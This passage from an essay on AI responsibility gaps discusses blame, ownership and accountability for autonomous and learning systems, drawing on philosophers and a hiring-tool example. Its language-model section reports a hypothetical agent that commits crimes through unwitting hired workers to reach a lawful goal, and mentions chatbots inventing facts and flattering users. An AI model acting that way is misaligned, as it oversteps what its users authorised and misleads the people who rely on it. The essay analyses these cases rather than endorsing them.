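Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, base responsibility on contributing to an outcome rather than controlling it. Someone is responsible if they chose freely, if they were a cause of the outcome under the sufficient-set test that Porter and colleagues also suggest, and if they had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to be a cause. The alternative need not have changed the outcome. If two snipers both shoot a victim, each is responsible even if the other would have fired anyway, because each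 could have avoided being a cause. But a driver who gives up his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because it would be unreasonable to expect him to risk his life.

This test leaves no gaps in the example of the off switch, where the companies act at the same moment:

| Rule | What went wrong | Responsible under the strict test | Responsible under the contribution test |
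|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | System ran on; neither acted | Nobody | Both |
| Joint | System ran on; only the vendor acted | Nobody | Deployer |
| Joint | Wrongful shutdown | Both | Both |
| Solo | System ran on | Both | Both |
| Solo | Wrongful shutdown by the vendor alone | Nobody | Vendor |

The contribution test seems closer to how most people would judge these cases, and it doesn't let the vendor excuse itself under the joint rule by saying that the deployer would never have acted. But it is only one of several possible tests. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* (Duijf, 2023) distinguishes seven criteria based on contributing to an outcome or making it more likely, and shows that they are logically distinct. A rule that somebody must always be responsible is therefore incomplete until it specifies which test to use.

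Braham and van Hees find few cases in which a committee's decision leaves no one responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagined three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether they can bear the loss of pay, and they buy the device only if a majority says yes to each question. Each worker says no to a different question, so all three oppose the purchase, but every question passes by two votes to one. Pettit concluded that none of the workers is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that each could have voted no on every question, so all three are responsible if voting against one's beliefs is a reasonable option. It may not be reasonable for a panel of experts, whose job is to report what they believe.

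In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) agree that Pettit's procedure leaves no responsibility gap if people may vote insincerely, but they show that some other procedures still leave one. They also prove that no gaps arise in a large class of procedures, roughly those where each criterion can push the decision in only one direction.

Responsibility gaps also remain outside committees. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, describe two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place and went to different ones. Both places were equally likely, so neither friend had a better option. Similarly, a vendor might wait for a phone call while the deployer posts its warning in a shared chat, because they never agreed how to raise an alarm.

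The same paper proves that, even under this more generous test, a procedure without a dictator can rule out gaps only if it sometimes leaves people responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair chooses Ben. Only Alice and Ben are theorists. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a theorist, and the chair is responsible for both.

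Braham and van Hees accept this fragmentation because they think dictators and responsibility gaps are worse. It also suits an AI supply chain quite well, since a vendor can answer for an untested update and a deployer for the cut-off it set. But each can argue that the other's part mattered more.

### When anyone could act

Under the solo rule, both companies are responsible if a faulty system keeps running, but each may still wait for the other to stop it. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Everyone would rather act than see the job left undone, but would prefer that someone else did it.

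Suppose n engineers notice that a ranking tool is behaving oddly. Reporting it takes one hour (c), and if nobody does, each of them will lose five hours (b) to the clean-up, so c/b is 0.2. Let q be the chance that any one engineer stays silent. An engineer who reports saves b − c hours for certain. One who stays silent saves b hours unless all the others stay silent too, an average of b(1 − q^(n−1)). If everyone behaves alike and nobody can do better by changing, the two amounts must be equal, so q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n engineers stay silent is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

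| Number of engineers | Chance that a given engineer reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

Adding engineers makes it more likely that nobody reports the problem, because each relies more on the others. The risk approaches 20% as the group grows, but never reaches it.

Assigning the task to one engineer solves the problem without changing how long reporting takes or how much anyone gains from a report. The others expect her to report, so they stay silent. She expects them to stay silent, so she reports, because one hour is less than five. The chance that nobody reports falls to zero. Her payoff is b − c, which was everyone's average payoff without an assignment, so she is no worse off on average, and the others are better off.

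However, this assumes that the owner can do the job. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she is ill or locked out of the reporting system, and the others can't tell. Each of them still does better by staying silent, because a 10% risk of losing five hours is an expected loss of half an hour, while reporting takes a full hour. The chance that nobody reports is then 10%, which is lower than the 18% for an unassigned group of 20 but higher than the 4% for an unassigned pair. Naming an owner therefore helps most in large groups, and an unreliable owner can make a small group less likely to report.

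The owner also needs a reason to act. In the warehouse case, most of the harm falls on the applicants, who don't decide whether to report. If reporting takes an engineer an hour and doesn't benefit her, she won't do it, whether or not she is the owner. An owner would report if not reporting carried a penalty that outweighed the lost hour.

Mohsen and Naumov's case for having several responsible agents depends on why agents fail. A second agent is a useful backup if the first fails by accident, but adding more agents can make things worse if they hold back because somebody else might act. Automated checks probably fail mostly by accident, and busy employees probably fail partly because they hold back, though measuring how much they do so requires experiments on diffusion of responsibility.

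Both models leave out fairness, competence and degrees of blame. The logistics company could satisfy Naumov and Tao's theorem by giving its most junior recruiter sole control of the off switch, and it could solve the volunteer's dilemma by assigning her the task of using it. Neither model requires anyone to train her to recognise a faulty ranking, or to support her if she stops the tool during a busy week. If she leaves a biased tool running, then under the strict test she is just as responsible as a director with the same power who ignored three warnings.

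## Do learning machines create harms for which no human is to blame?

On Naumov and Tao's definition, someone with sole control of an off switch is responsible for a harm only if she knew how to prevent it. A machine that keeps learning while people use it could put that knowledge out of everyone's reach. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such machines cause harms for which it would be unjust to blame any human. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

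1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines often have too little knowledge and control.
3. The machine cannot take the blame instead.
4. Therefore, for some of the harms these machines cause, nobody is to blame.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. An operator who follows the manual therefore has control and takes on responsibility, but if the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it starts a house fire during normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. But no manual can describe behaviour that a machine has yet to learn.

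He imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses the records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and free of errors, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and, while galloping, runs into a child.

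Programmers have less control over a machine the more it learns for itself. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct a mistake, but one who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and has to infer it from tests. If the network also learns in use, earlier tests go out of date, and its designer has to allow some errors because it learns by trial and error. Matthias adds that people often can't supervise these machines, because the machines work too fast or are used where there are no experts. He thinks society won't give them up and will therefore have to deal with the responsibility gap.

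The hiring tool in the warehouse case only partly fits this description. Nobody could read the new model's preferences directly, but the model didn't change between updates, and the vendor could have tested it in March.

### One person and one machine

Naumov and Tao point out that philosophers use "responsibility gap" both for group decisions and for harms done by something that lacks moral agency. The second use is closer to Matthias's concern. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be plenty of blame but it is hard to determine each person's share, whereas a learning machine may cause harm for which no one is to blame.

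Suppose a retired engineer designs, builds, programs and trains a robot to carry firewood around her land, and only she uses it. The robot learns from experience which ground is easiest to cross. She limits it to walking speed, puts up a fence and watches it for six months. Then a rare storm piles snow to the top of the fence. The robot has learned that packed snow is easy to cross, so it drives over the drift and breaks a walker's leg. Since nobody else built or used the robot, this can't be a problem of many hands, and if the engineer isn't to blame, nobody is.

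Serious harm can be hard to blame on anyone even when no learning machine is involved. If a paper form passes through forty clerks and each makes a small mistake, the mistakes may together cause such harm.

The remedies differ too. Complete records would let an investigator work out much of what each clerk did, but they wouldn't help with the robot, because everyone already knows the engineer did everything. Naming her as its owner wouldn't help either, since the title wouldn't have let her foresee the snowdrift.

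### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but acted for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

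The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Sparrow thinks that if the weapon also learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He agrees that officers can be blamed when they use existing weapons, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But he argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but can't fully understand the moral side of what they do.

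The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold it responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way we would sympathize with. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer keep soldiers out of danger. He also holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

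Sparrow's argument depends on autonomous weapons making a kind of choice that is more than unpredictability but less than full moral agency. He admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious". If the weapon is only a complicated device that sometimes does unexpected things, the comparison with artillery still holds and the officer is responsible.

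Few writers dispute that present systems can't take the blame. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that people can judge a language model's outputs as right or wrong, but that the model lacks the capacity for commitment that moral responsibility requires. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, however, argues that there can be reasons to punish robots. Even if that is right, punishing the robot would do little for the walker with the broken leg, since the robot has no money and can't apologise sincerely.

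### Recklessness, foresight and indirect control

The premise about makers and operators is much easier to attack. Someone who can't predict a machine can usually still decide whether to switch it on, and switching it on may be reckless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the examples of a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. They say such people "could and should have known better". They find it more controversial to blame developers in this way, because developers have less power over managerial decisions.

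Matthias anticipated this objection in a footnote about an elevator that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he calls that "a different point" from being responsible for what one elevator did. These two kinds of responsibility seem closer than he allows. A drunk driver may have lost control long before the crash, but most people would blame him for the crash as well as for setting off.

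In a second footnote, Matthias supposes that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, but says this statistical knowledge doesn't help settle who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But Thompson's point about executives applies here too: not knowing of a specific mistake is no excuse when mistakes of that kind were likely. On Matthias's figure, a manufacturer that sells 1,000 elevators should expect about 30 to fall short. Selling them is reasonable if the worst result is a missed meeting, but if hospitals will use them to move emergency patients, the manufacturer should add a manual override. It would be to blame for leaving this out, even though it couldn't know which elevator would fail.

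Another of Matthias's examples counts against his argument. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no specialist, and its programmer has made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. The programmer isn't to blame when a healthy patient gets a false alarm, because he made a sensible trade-off. Ignorance can't be his excuse, since he foresaw errors of this kind.

It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the foreseeable failure. "Something might go wrong" is true of every machine, so if foreseeing that were enough for blame, everyone would be to blame for every failure. Hardly anyone would foresee something as specific as "the robot will cross the fence on a snowdrift", so hardly anyone would be to blame. "The robot might leave the land and hit someone" seems about right. The engineer evidently foresaw this, because she built a fence, so whether she is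 to blame depends on whether the fence was a good enough precaution.

Control can also be indirect. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, just as they can be for employees without controlling their every movement. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, report an argument by another philosopher, Ezio Di Nucci, that people use autonomous technologies to gain control. With the learning elevator, for example, nobody decides where each car waits, but the building's manager has more control over how long people queue.

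Di Nucci goes further and claims that people who delegate a decision lose none of their responsibility for the result. Danaher discusses a variation on Di Nucci's examples in which hospital managers let a machine divide their budget among different treatments. On Di Nucci's view, the managers are as responsible for the result as if they had divided the money themselves.

### Is a blameless harm a gap?

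Danaher's answer to Di Nucci is probably the best reply defenders of the gap have. He argues that a decision to delegate can be fully justified and blameless, and that it is separate from the decision that follows. Suppose two farmers take a land dispute to a well-qualified arbitrator, who makes a bad ruling. The farmers did nothing wrong by going to her, and she can answer for the ruling. If they had gone to an equally reliable machine, they would still have done nothing wrong, but nobody could answer for the ruling.

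The objections about recklessness and foresight therefore cover only cases in which someone took an unreasonable risk. They give no grounds for blaming anyone if the engineer's precautions were reasonable.

Many critics accept this but deny that it amounts to a gap. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that technology does not create one. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, and there is still no gap.

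Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also argue that some of these harms are blameless. They think designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They worry about a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They describe a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have or imitate, and propose a "duty of moral control". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

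This dispute is partly about what "responsibility gap" means. If it means any harm caused by a machine for which no human meets the conditions for blame, the snowdrift accident is one. The critics are asking whether anything has gone morally wrong when such a harm occurs. In the robot's case, the answer may well be no, since well-kept trees also fall and break people's legs. Sparrow thinks the answer is yes in war, because he believes an enemy is owed someone who can answer for the killing.

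Focusing on control is useful in practice because someone can act on it before anyone gets hurt. The engineer could ask whether her robot was safe enough to use near a footpath, but asking who would be to blame for an accident wouldn't help her decide how high to build the fence.

It is often unclear what counts as safe enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's argument that bridges and buildings also sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. They reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people disagree about whether AI can have similar ones. They also object to letting technical experts decide what is safe enough, because experts may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect. For this reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases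 have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions. When a company claims that nobody was to blame for a harm, this may be only because nobody had set a standard.

### Wanting someone to punish

People may want to punish someone for a harm even if the philosophers are right that nobody is to blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher distinguishes two gaps that can result. In a liability gap, nobody has to pay, for example because the victim can't show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Lawmakers can fill this gap with insurance funds or with strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault. In a retribution gap, which an insurance payment doesn't fill, people want to punish a culpable wrongdoer but nobody deserves the punishment.

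Danaher's case rests partly on psychology. He cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even at a cost to themselves, and others suggesting that people match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. This is reasonable evidence that people want to punish wrongdoers, though it doesn't show how strongly they would want to punish a robot's maker. Danaher also holds that retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so it doesn't apply to a programmer who was merely careless. A retribution gap can therefore remain even when someone is a little to blame, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think designers often are.

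Danaher's later paper argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having because of tragic choices, in which every option breaks a serious moral obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail one of them. People sometimes pretend there is no conflict, or make the choice themselves and live with the guilt. They can also pass the choice to someone else, but that person then carries the burden, as the people who review disturbing posts for Facebook do. Present machines don't suffer from making such choices, so delegating to one can spare everyone that burden, but only if nobody then insists on tracing the blame back to a human.

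Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the moral conflict into account. He also warns that delegating too much could weaken people's own moral judgement. His limits exclude many decisions, including some that hurt people. Choosing twelve people to interview out of 600 is hard on those who miss out, but whether to mark down old certificates is not a moral dilemma. A company that called such a choice tragic would mainly be protecting itself.

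### Language-model agents

Recent work applies Matthias's argument to language models, including agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an agent that receives a lawful goal and commits a crime to achieve it, hiring people online for the physical work. The workers don't know they are taking part in a crime, so they lack criminal intent. The agent isn't a legal person, and neither its developer nor its user could predict what it would do. Agents can already hire people this way. In February 2026, one advertised on the platform RentAHuman for someone to meet its user in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

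Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and would also use offences based on recklessness. The recklessness offences imply that a human can be to blame, because deploying an unpredictable machine can itself be blameworthy. A court can examine a user's choice to give an agent a credit card with no spending limit, whatever the agent buys. Strict liability, however, can make a careful user answer for a crime she isn't to blame for.

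*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds a responsibility gap when people ask language models for advice. Some of the causes it gives concern the model. Nobody can easily explain why it chose a particular word, and nobody decided that it should invent facts or flatter its users. Another cause is that engineers, designers, service providers and regulators can each point to the system's complexity to reduce their own share of responsibility. Better contracts could reduce this problem of many hands, but they can't make the model's next answer predictable. Still, invented facts and flattery are now well-known types of failure, so a company that sells medical advice from a chatbot can hardly say that it didn't foresee them.

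### What naming an owner could change

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blame is one of four things that can be missing, and a named owner would affect some of them more than others. The table uses their examples, slightly simplified.

| Gap | Example | What a named owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A self-driving car crashes in a way no individual could have predicted | Little, unless the owner neglected a duty such as testing |
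| Moral accountability | A doctor can't explain an AI system's diagnosis to her patient | Little, unless the owner can get an explanation the doctor understands |
| Public accountability | A contractor can't or won't explain errors in a state's welfare system | A forum would have someone to question, but the contractor could still withhold the facts |
| Active responsibility | A manager sees only the benefits of a product and doesn't think its harms are his concern | Potentially a lot, because looking for harms becomes somebody's job |

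The gap in active responsibility can remain even when people know their duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a soldier who knows the law of war but hasn't had enough training on a new AI weapon and can't resist pressure from superiors to misuse it. An appointment letter wouldn't give the soldier the training or independence they lack.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing systems for "meaningful human control", which includes a condition they call tracing. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and can't do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does, and be able to fulfil that responsibility. A company could use this condition as a test for choosing an owner.

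Better explanations of the system's outputs wouldn't be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that experts may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour only afterwards, and such an explanation doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the behaviour. After the accident, the engineer could probably work out from the robot's records why it crossed the snowdrift. She could explain this fully to the walker and pay the hospital bill without being to blame, unless people can take on blame simply by agreeing to it.

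## Can someone become responsible for an AI system by agreeing to own it?

Suppose the engineer had written to her neighbours before switching on her firewood robot, promising to take the blame for anything it did. After the accident, the walker could hold her to that promise, and she would owe an explanation and probably some money. But she would have built the same fence and watched the robot for the same six months without the letter, so it is hard to see how the letter could make her more blameworthy. Every named-owner requirement relies on such a promise, and its fairness depends on what kinds of responsibility the promise can create.

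### The "blank check"

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that a person can become responsible for what an autonomous weapon does by agreeing to be. They share Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible, and that neither the programmer nor the weapon can be. But they think he overlooked the possibility that a president or general could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, even if the agreement is her only connection to it. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the person who bears it is known in advance but its extent is not.

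The argument starts from the fact that people can create some relations by agreement. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers keep using it that way. People can attach blame to someone in the same way. Doing this to someone who hasn't agreed is scapegoating, which is unfair because the choice of person is arbitrary. If a well-informed person freely accepts the blame beforehand, the choice is no longer arbitrary, so others may fairly blame and punish her. In exchange, she gets the prestige of high office and the credit for anything the weapons do well.

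Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse these weapons. They expect a commander who faced punishment to check the weapons carefully, and they say the weapons shouldn't be deployed if nobody will sign. They also suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign.

They compare the proposal to two familiar practices. People who join a medical experiment take on some responsibility by consenting to it, and a ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace that conduct to her. Neither comparison shows that consent can make a blameless person blameworthy. A patient who consents to a known risk of nausea gives up some grounds for complaint, but she isn't to blame for being sick. A navy may dismiss a captain because an officer ran the ship aground while she slept, and she may accept this as part of the job. But if she had trained him well and had no reason to doubt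 him, few people would conclude that she had done anything wrong.

The proposal also combines signing with deciding to deploy, since the same commander usually does both. Suppose one general sends untested weapons into a town but refuses to sign, and another signs because her post requires it but has no say over deployment. The first seems far more blameworthy. Much of the proposal's appeal therefore probably comes from the decision to deploy, which people could criticise as reckless even without a signature.

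Kiener's objection to the "blank check" rests on the distinction he draws in *AI and Responsibility* between answering for a harm and being to blame for it. Blame, unlike sadness or disappointment, implies that someone was at fault. If the general was careless, she is to blame whether or not she signed, and signing can't make her careless if she took every reasonable precaution. Champagne and Tonkens do consider the complaint that she may not have caused the harm, and they answer that an agreement can stand in for a causal link. That doesn't meet Kiener's objection, because an agreement can't stand in for fault.

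Agreement works much better for liability. A mother who guarantees her son's rent must pay if he doesn't, even though she did nothing wrong. In the same way, someone could guarantee compensation for harm done by an AI system.

Punishment is harder to justify. The law punishes people without proof of fault mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, and killing soldiers who are trying to surrender is a serious offence. The general also agrees only once, on taking up her post, when she can't know what she may be punished for. Letting her decide case by case would give her more control, but she could then decline the worst cases, and the responsibility gap would return.

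### Answering without being at fault

A person is answerable, in Kiener's sense, when others can ask her to give her reasons for what she did. People she has harmed can often demand an answer, and she may then also owe them an apology or a promise to take new precautions.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Even if the driver was sober, alert and within the speed limit, people would be appalled if he went home and said that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is not to blame but is still answerable, because he caused a type of harm that he had a duty to guard against. The driver owes the parents an account even if they already know exactly what happened, though he may only need to say that he did his best and that what went wrong was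 beyond his control.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but couldn't still has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had reason to keep the child safe, and since he no longer can, he has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

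Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The driver neglected nothing, and the dispute is over whether a careful person owes anything when his precautions fail. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for example, thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. But Kiener's view easily explains why it would be wrong for the driver to simply shrug off the accident, which is harder to explain on Shoemaker's view.

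With AI, this view produces too many responsible people rather than too few. Engineers, testers, managers and users may all contribute to a harm that each had a duty to guard against, so all are answerable. Nobody could realistically question them all, and singling one out would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that a person who voluntarily takes responsibility solves this problem by giving the others permission to single her out. This describes a willing named owner quite well. It also answers the objection that a signature can't create responsibility from nothing, since the owner was already answerable along with everyone else.

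Kiener also defends the bolder claim that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, even when they otherwise would not be. Kiener's book (2025) treats this as a new normative power, meaning an ability to change what one owes to others by an act of will. Promising is a familiar example of a normative power. It gives the person who receives the promise some control, because she can insist on it or release the promiser. The walker may want something similar from the engineer. A printed report could fully explain the accident, but it wouldn't give the walker a person who owed her the explanation.

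Only someone involved in making or using a system can take responsibility for it in this way. If a stranger in another city declared himself answerable for the robot, the walker might feel insulted, and the declaration could draw attention away from the engineer. Someone who was involved can make the declaration before or after the harm. Answering for a system is a much lighter burden than being punished for it, so an employer can more fairly make answering a condition of a job.

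Accepting a penalty is different from answering for a failure. Suppose a clerk's mistake destroys the medical records of 10,000 patients and the health minister resigns. She has accepted a penalty, but parliament must now question a successor who wasn't there, and the patients still have no records. She might have answered for the loss better by staying for six months to explain it and oversee the recovery. A company that dismisses an AI system's owner as soon as something goes wrong likewise removes the person who promised to explain.

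### What makers owe without signing anything

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that the people who build AI systems must respond to the harm these systems cause, whether or not they have agreed to. The argument begins with a family dinner at which an angry child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up, even though they didn't pour the gravy or tell the child to. Parents who only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

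Goetze calls the parents' connection to what the child did "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The parents have spent years shaping how the child behaves, though the child chose to pour the gravy. Similarly, engineers choose a system's training data, what to reward and when training is finished, though they don't choose each output. When the system causes harm, Goetze thinks they should take on some of the duties of a guilty person, such as apologising, explaining what happened, compensating victims where possible and correcting the system.

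Goetze prefers this to strict liability or a professional code because it builds on what people already expect of one another, whereas those alternatives add new rules from above. But those expectations are much clearer for parents than for software engineers. Goetze also says that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, and that only strong entanglement creates a duty. Oddly, this means that if two engineers did the same work on the same model, the one who loves her profession might owe the victims an apology, while the one who works only for the salary merely has some reason to offer one. A better measure of entanglement would be what each engineer contributed and could have changed.

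If Goetze is broadly right, an engineer keeps these duties even if they refuse to sign or someone else in the chain signs as owner.

### The head of recruitment signs

Suppose the logistics company's head of recruitment signs a form in January accepting "full responsibility" for the ranking tool. In March the developer updates the model, this time without publishing notes, and the older applicants drop to around 200th place.

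Because she signed, the applicants have someone to question, and she can't reply that they should have picked someone else involved. She owes them an honest account, so she must press the vendor for the facts. She has also taken on a duty to see that the company repairs the harm, for example by having someone read the 560 unseen CVs and reopening the interviews.

The signature doesn't make her blameworthy for the update, because she didn't know about it and couldn't have stopped it. But a signature can contribute to blame indirectly, so the objection to the "blank check" is a little hasty. A lifeguard who has agreed to watch a pool is at fault if she reads a magazine while a child gets into trouble, because her agreement gave her a duty that she neglected. A sunbather who did the same may not be at fault.

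The head of recruitment's responsibility therefore depends heavily on exactly what she agreed to do. She can't keep a promise to test the tool after every update if nobody tells her about updates, but she can keep a promise to test it on the first of each month. If the update arrives on 8 March and she skips the test on 1 April, she is at least partly to blame for the rejections that follow, but not for those between 8 and 31 March, however the form describes her responsibility. She might also be at fault for signing if she knew she would never have time to run the tests and let the company rely on her anyway.

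Even when one person has signed as the owner, someone else may be to blame. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does if they caused it by intentionally creating the conditions for it. Suppose a director who wanted younger staff gave a recruiter very little time so that she would throw out the longest CVs unread, and she did. On this view the director is to blame for the recruiter's choice, whoever signed the form, although the recruiter may be to blame too.

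Responsibility accepted by signing also doesn't transfer easily. If the head of recruitment leaves, her successor can answer for how the company uses its hiring tool from then on. He can tell applicants rejected before he took over what the records show and apologise for the company, but he can't give his own reasons for those decisions because he had no part in them.

### Pressure, luck and debts nobody can pay

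The head of recruitment may not have signed freely. Champagne and Tonkens say that someone forced to sign isn't liable and that whoever forced her arguably is. They also make signing a non-negotiable condition of the commander's office. That is easier to defend for a president who sought the office than for a manager whose employer gives her a form and a few days to sign it. A duty isn't unfair just because an employee would rather not have it, but she accepts it more freely if she knew about it when she applied than if her employer adds it when she has a mortgage and no other offer. How free her consent must be also depends on what she is accepting. An employer can reasonably tell her to run a monthly test and answer applicants' letters, but it would need much freer consent before making her personally liable for millions. Champagne and Tonkens would let soldiers formally record that they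 are unwilling to use a weapon, and a company could offer its managers a similar option.

Even when someone freely agrees to own an AI system, a lot depends on luck. Suppose two heads of recruitment at different companies sign the same form and run the same tests, but only the first one's tool receives the biased update. It seems unfair to blame only her. Champagne and Tonkens would reply that she took a gamble and must accept the result. This has some force if she chose the tool, knew the risks and could have refused it. But a gambler who loses owes money without being a worse person than one who wins. Luck can fairly affect who has to pay or explain without affecting who deserves blame. The lorry driver would have had nothing to answer for if the child had stayed on the pavement, but an honest conversation is a much smaller burden than a punishment.

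Once an owner has signed, everyone else may also stop asking questions, as Thompson complained happens when leaders accept full responsibility. In principle they shouldn't, because someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, a point Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Giving the owner a large share of responsibility doesn't reduce the vendor's, though a busy investigator may act as if it does. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap AI creates results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and isn't inherent in the technology. If so, an investigation that stops at the owner will probably miss the choices that produced the gap. One remedy is to make finding the other contributors part of the owner's duty, alongside the kind of overseers Thompson proposes.

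The last difficulty is that the harm may be too large for the owner to compensate. If 40 applicants are each owed £5,000, the total is £200,000, which is more than most heads of recruitment could pay. Punishing the owner wouldn't raise the money. Champagne and Tonkens accept that victims may be dissatisfied with the punishment but think some fair retribution is better than none, though retribution does little for an applicant who lost a job. The company can solve most of this problem by paying the compensation itself and leaving the owner to make sure that it does.

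### Terms that both sides could accept

The head of recruitment could reasonably accept the assignment if she knew its terms before taking the job, or could refuse it without losing her current job. The form should list tasks she can actually perform, such as the monthly test, and give her the time and authority to perform them. Under its terms, the company should pay for any harm, and she should face discipline only for neglecting her tasks. The form should avoid the phrase "full responsibility" because it could mean anything from having to answer letters to facing a prison sentence.

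The applicants would want the company's contract to oblige the vendor to answer the owner's questions, because an owner who can't get facts from the vendor is of little use to them. They would also want the company to replace her promptly if she leaves, and they would want to remain free to pursue the vendor and the developer. The company could accept all this if its contracts let it recover money from whichever supplier was at fault.

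These terms leave a disagreement about cases in which everyone did their job. Suppose the head of recruitment ran every test, but older applicants lost interviews in the three weeks before she could detect the update. Those applicants would get an explanation, an apology and perhaps some money. Kiener doubts that they would also need someone to blame. An applicant who wants somebody punished may disagree, and Champagne and Tonkens would let the company offer the owner for punishment. The head of recruitment would be right to refuse ownership if it meant accepting punishment even when she had done her job.

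## What do developers, vendors and users think they are responsible for?

The logistics company's head of recruitment can find out what changed in March only if someone at the vendor considers it their job to tell her. Interviews with people who build AI suggest that many wouldn't. They accept that their systems might cause harm, but they expect someone else, usually in another team or company, to deal with it.

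### "I didn't make the gun"

Much of the later research builds on *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), which draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI, mostly engineers or researchers. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men.

Participants' sense of what they could control depended on how close they were to a finished product. A researcher with a general method for improving models said its uses were potentially endless, and he could think of no particular misuse that worried him. Another participant compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels. He didn't see how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations knew that translations could be biased and expected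 the next engineer to know it too. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who put the service to use.

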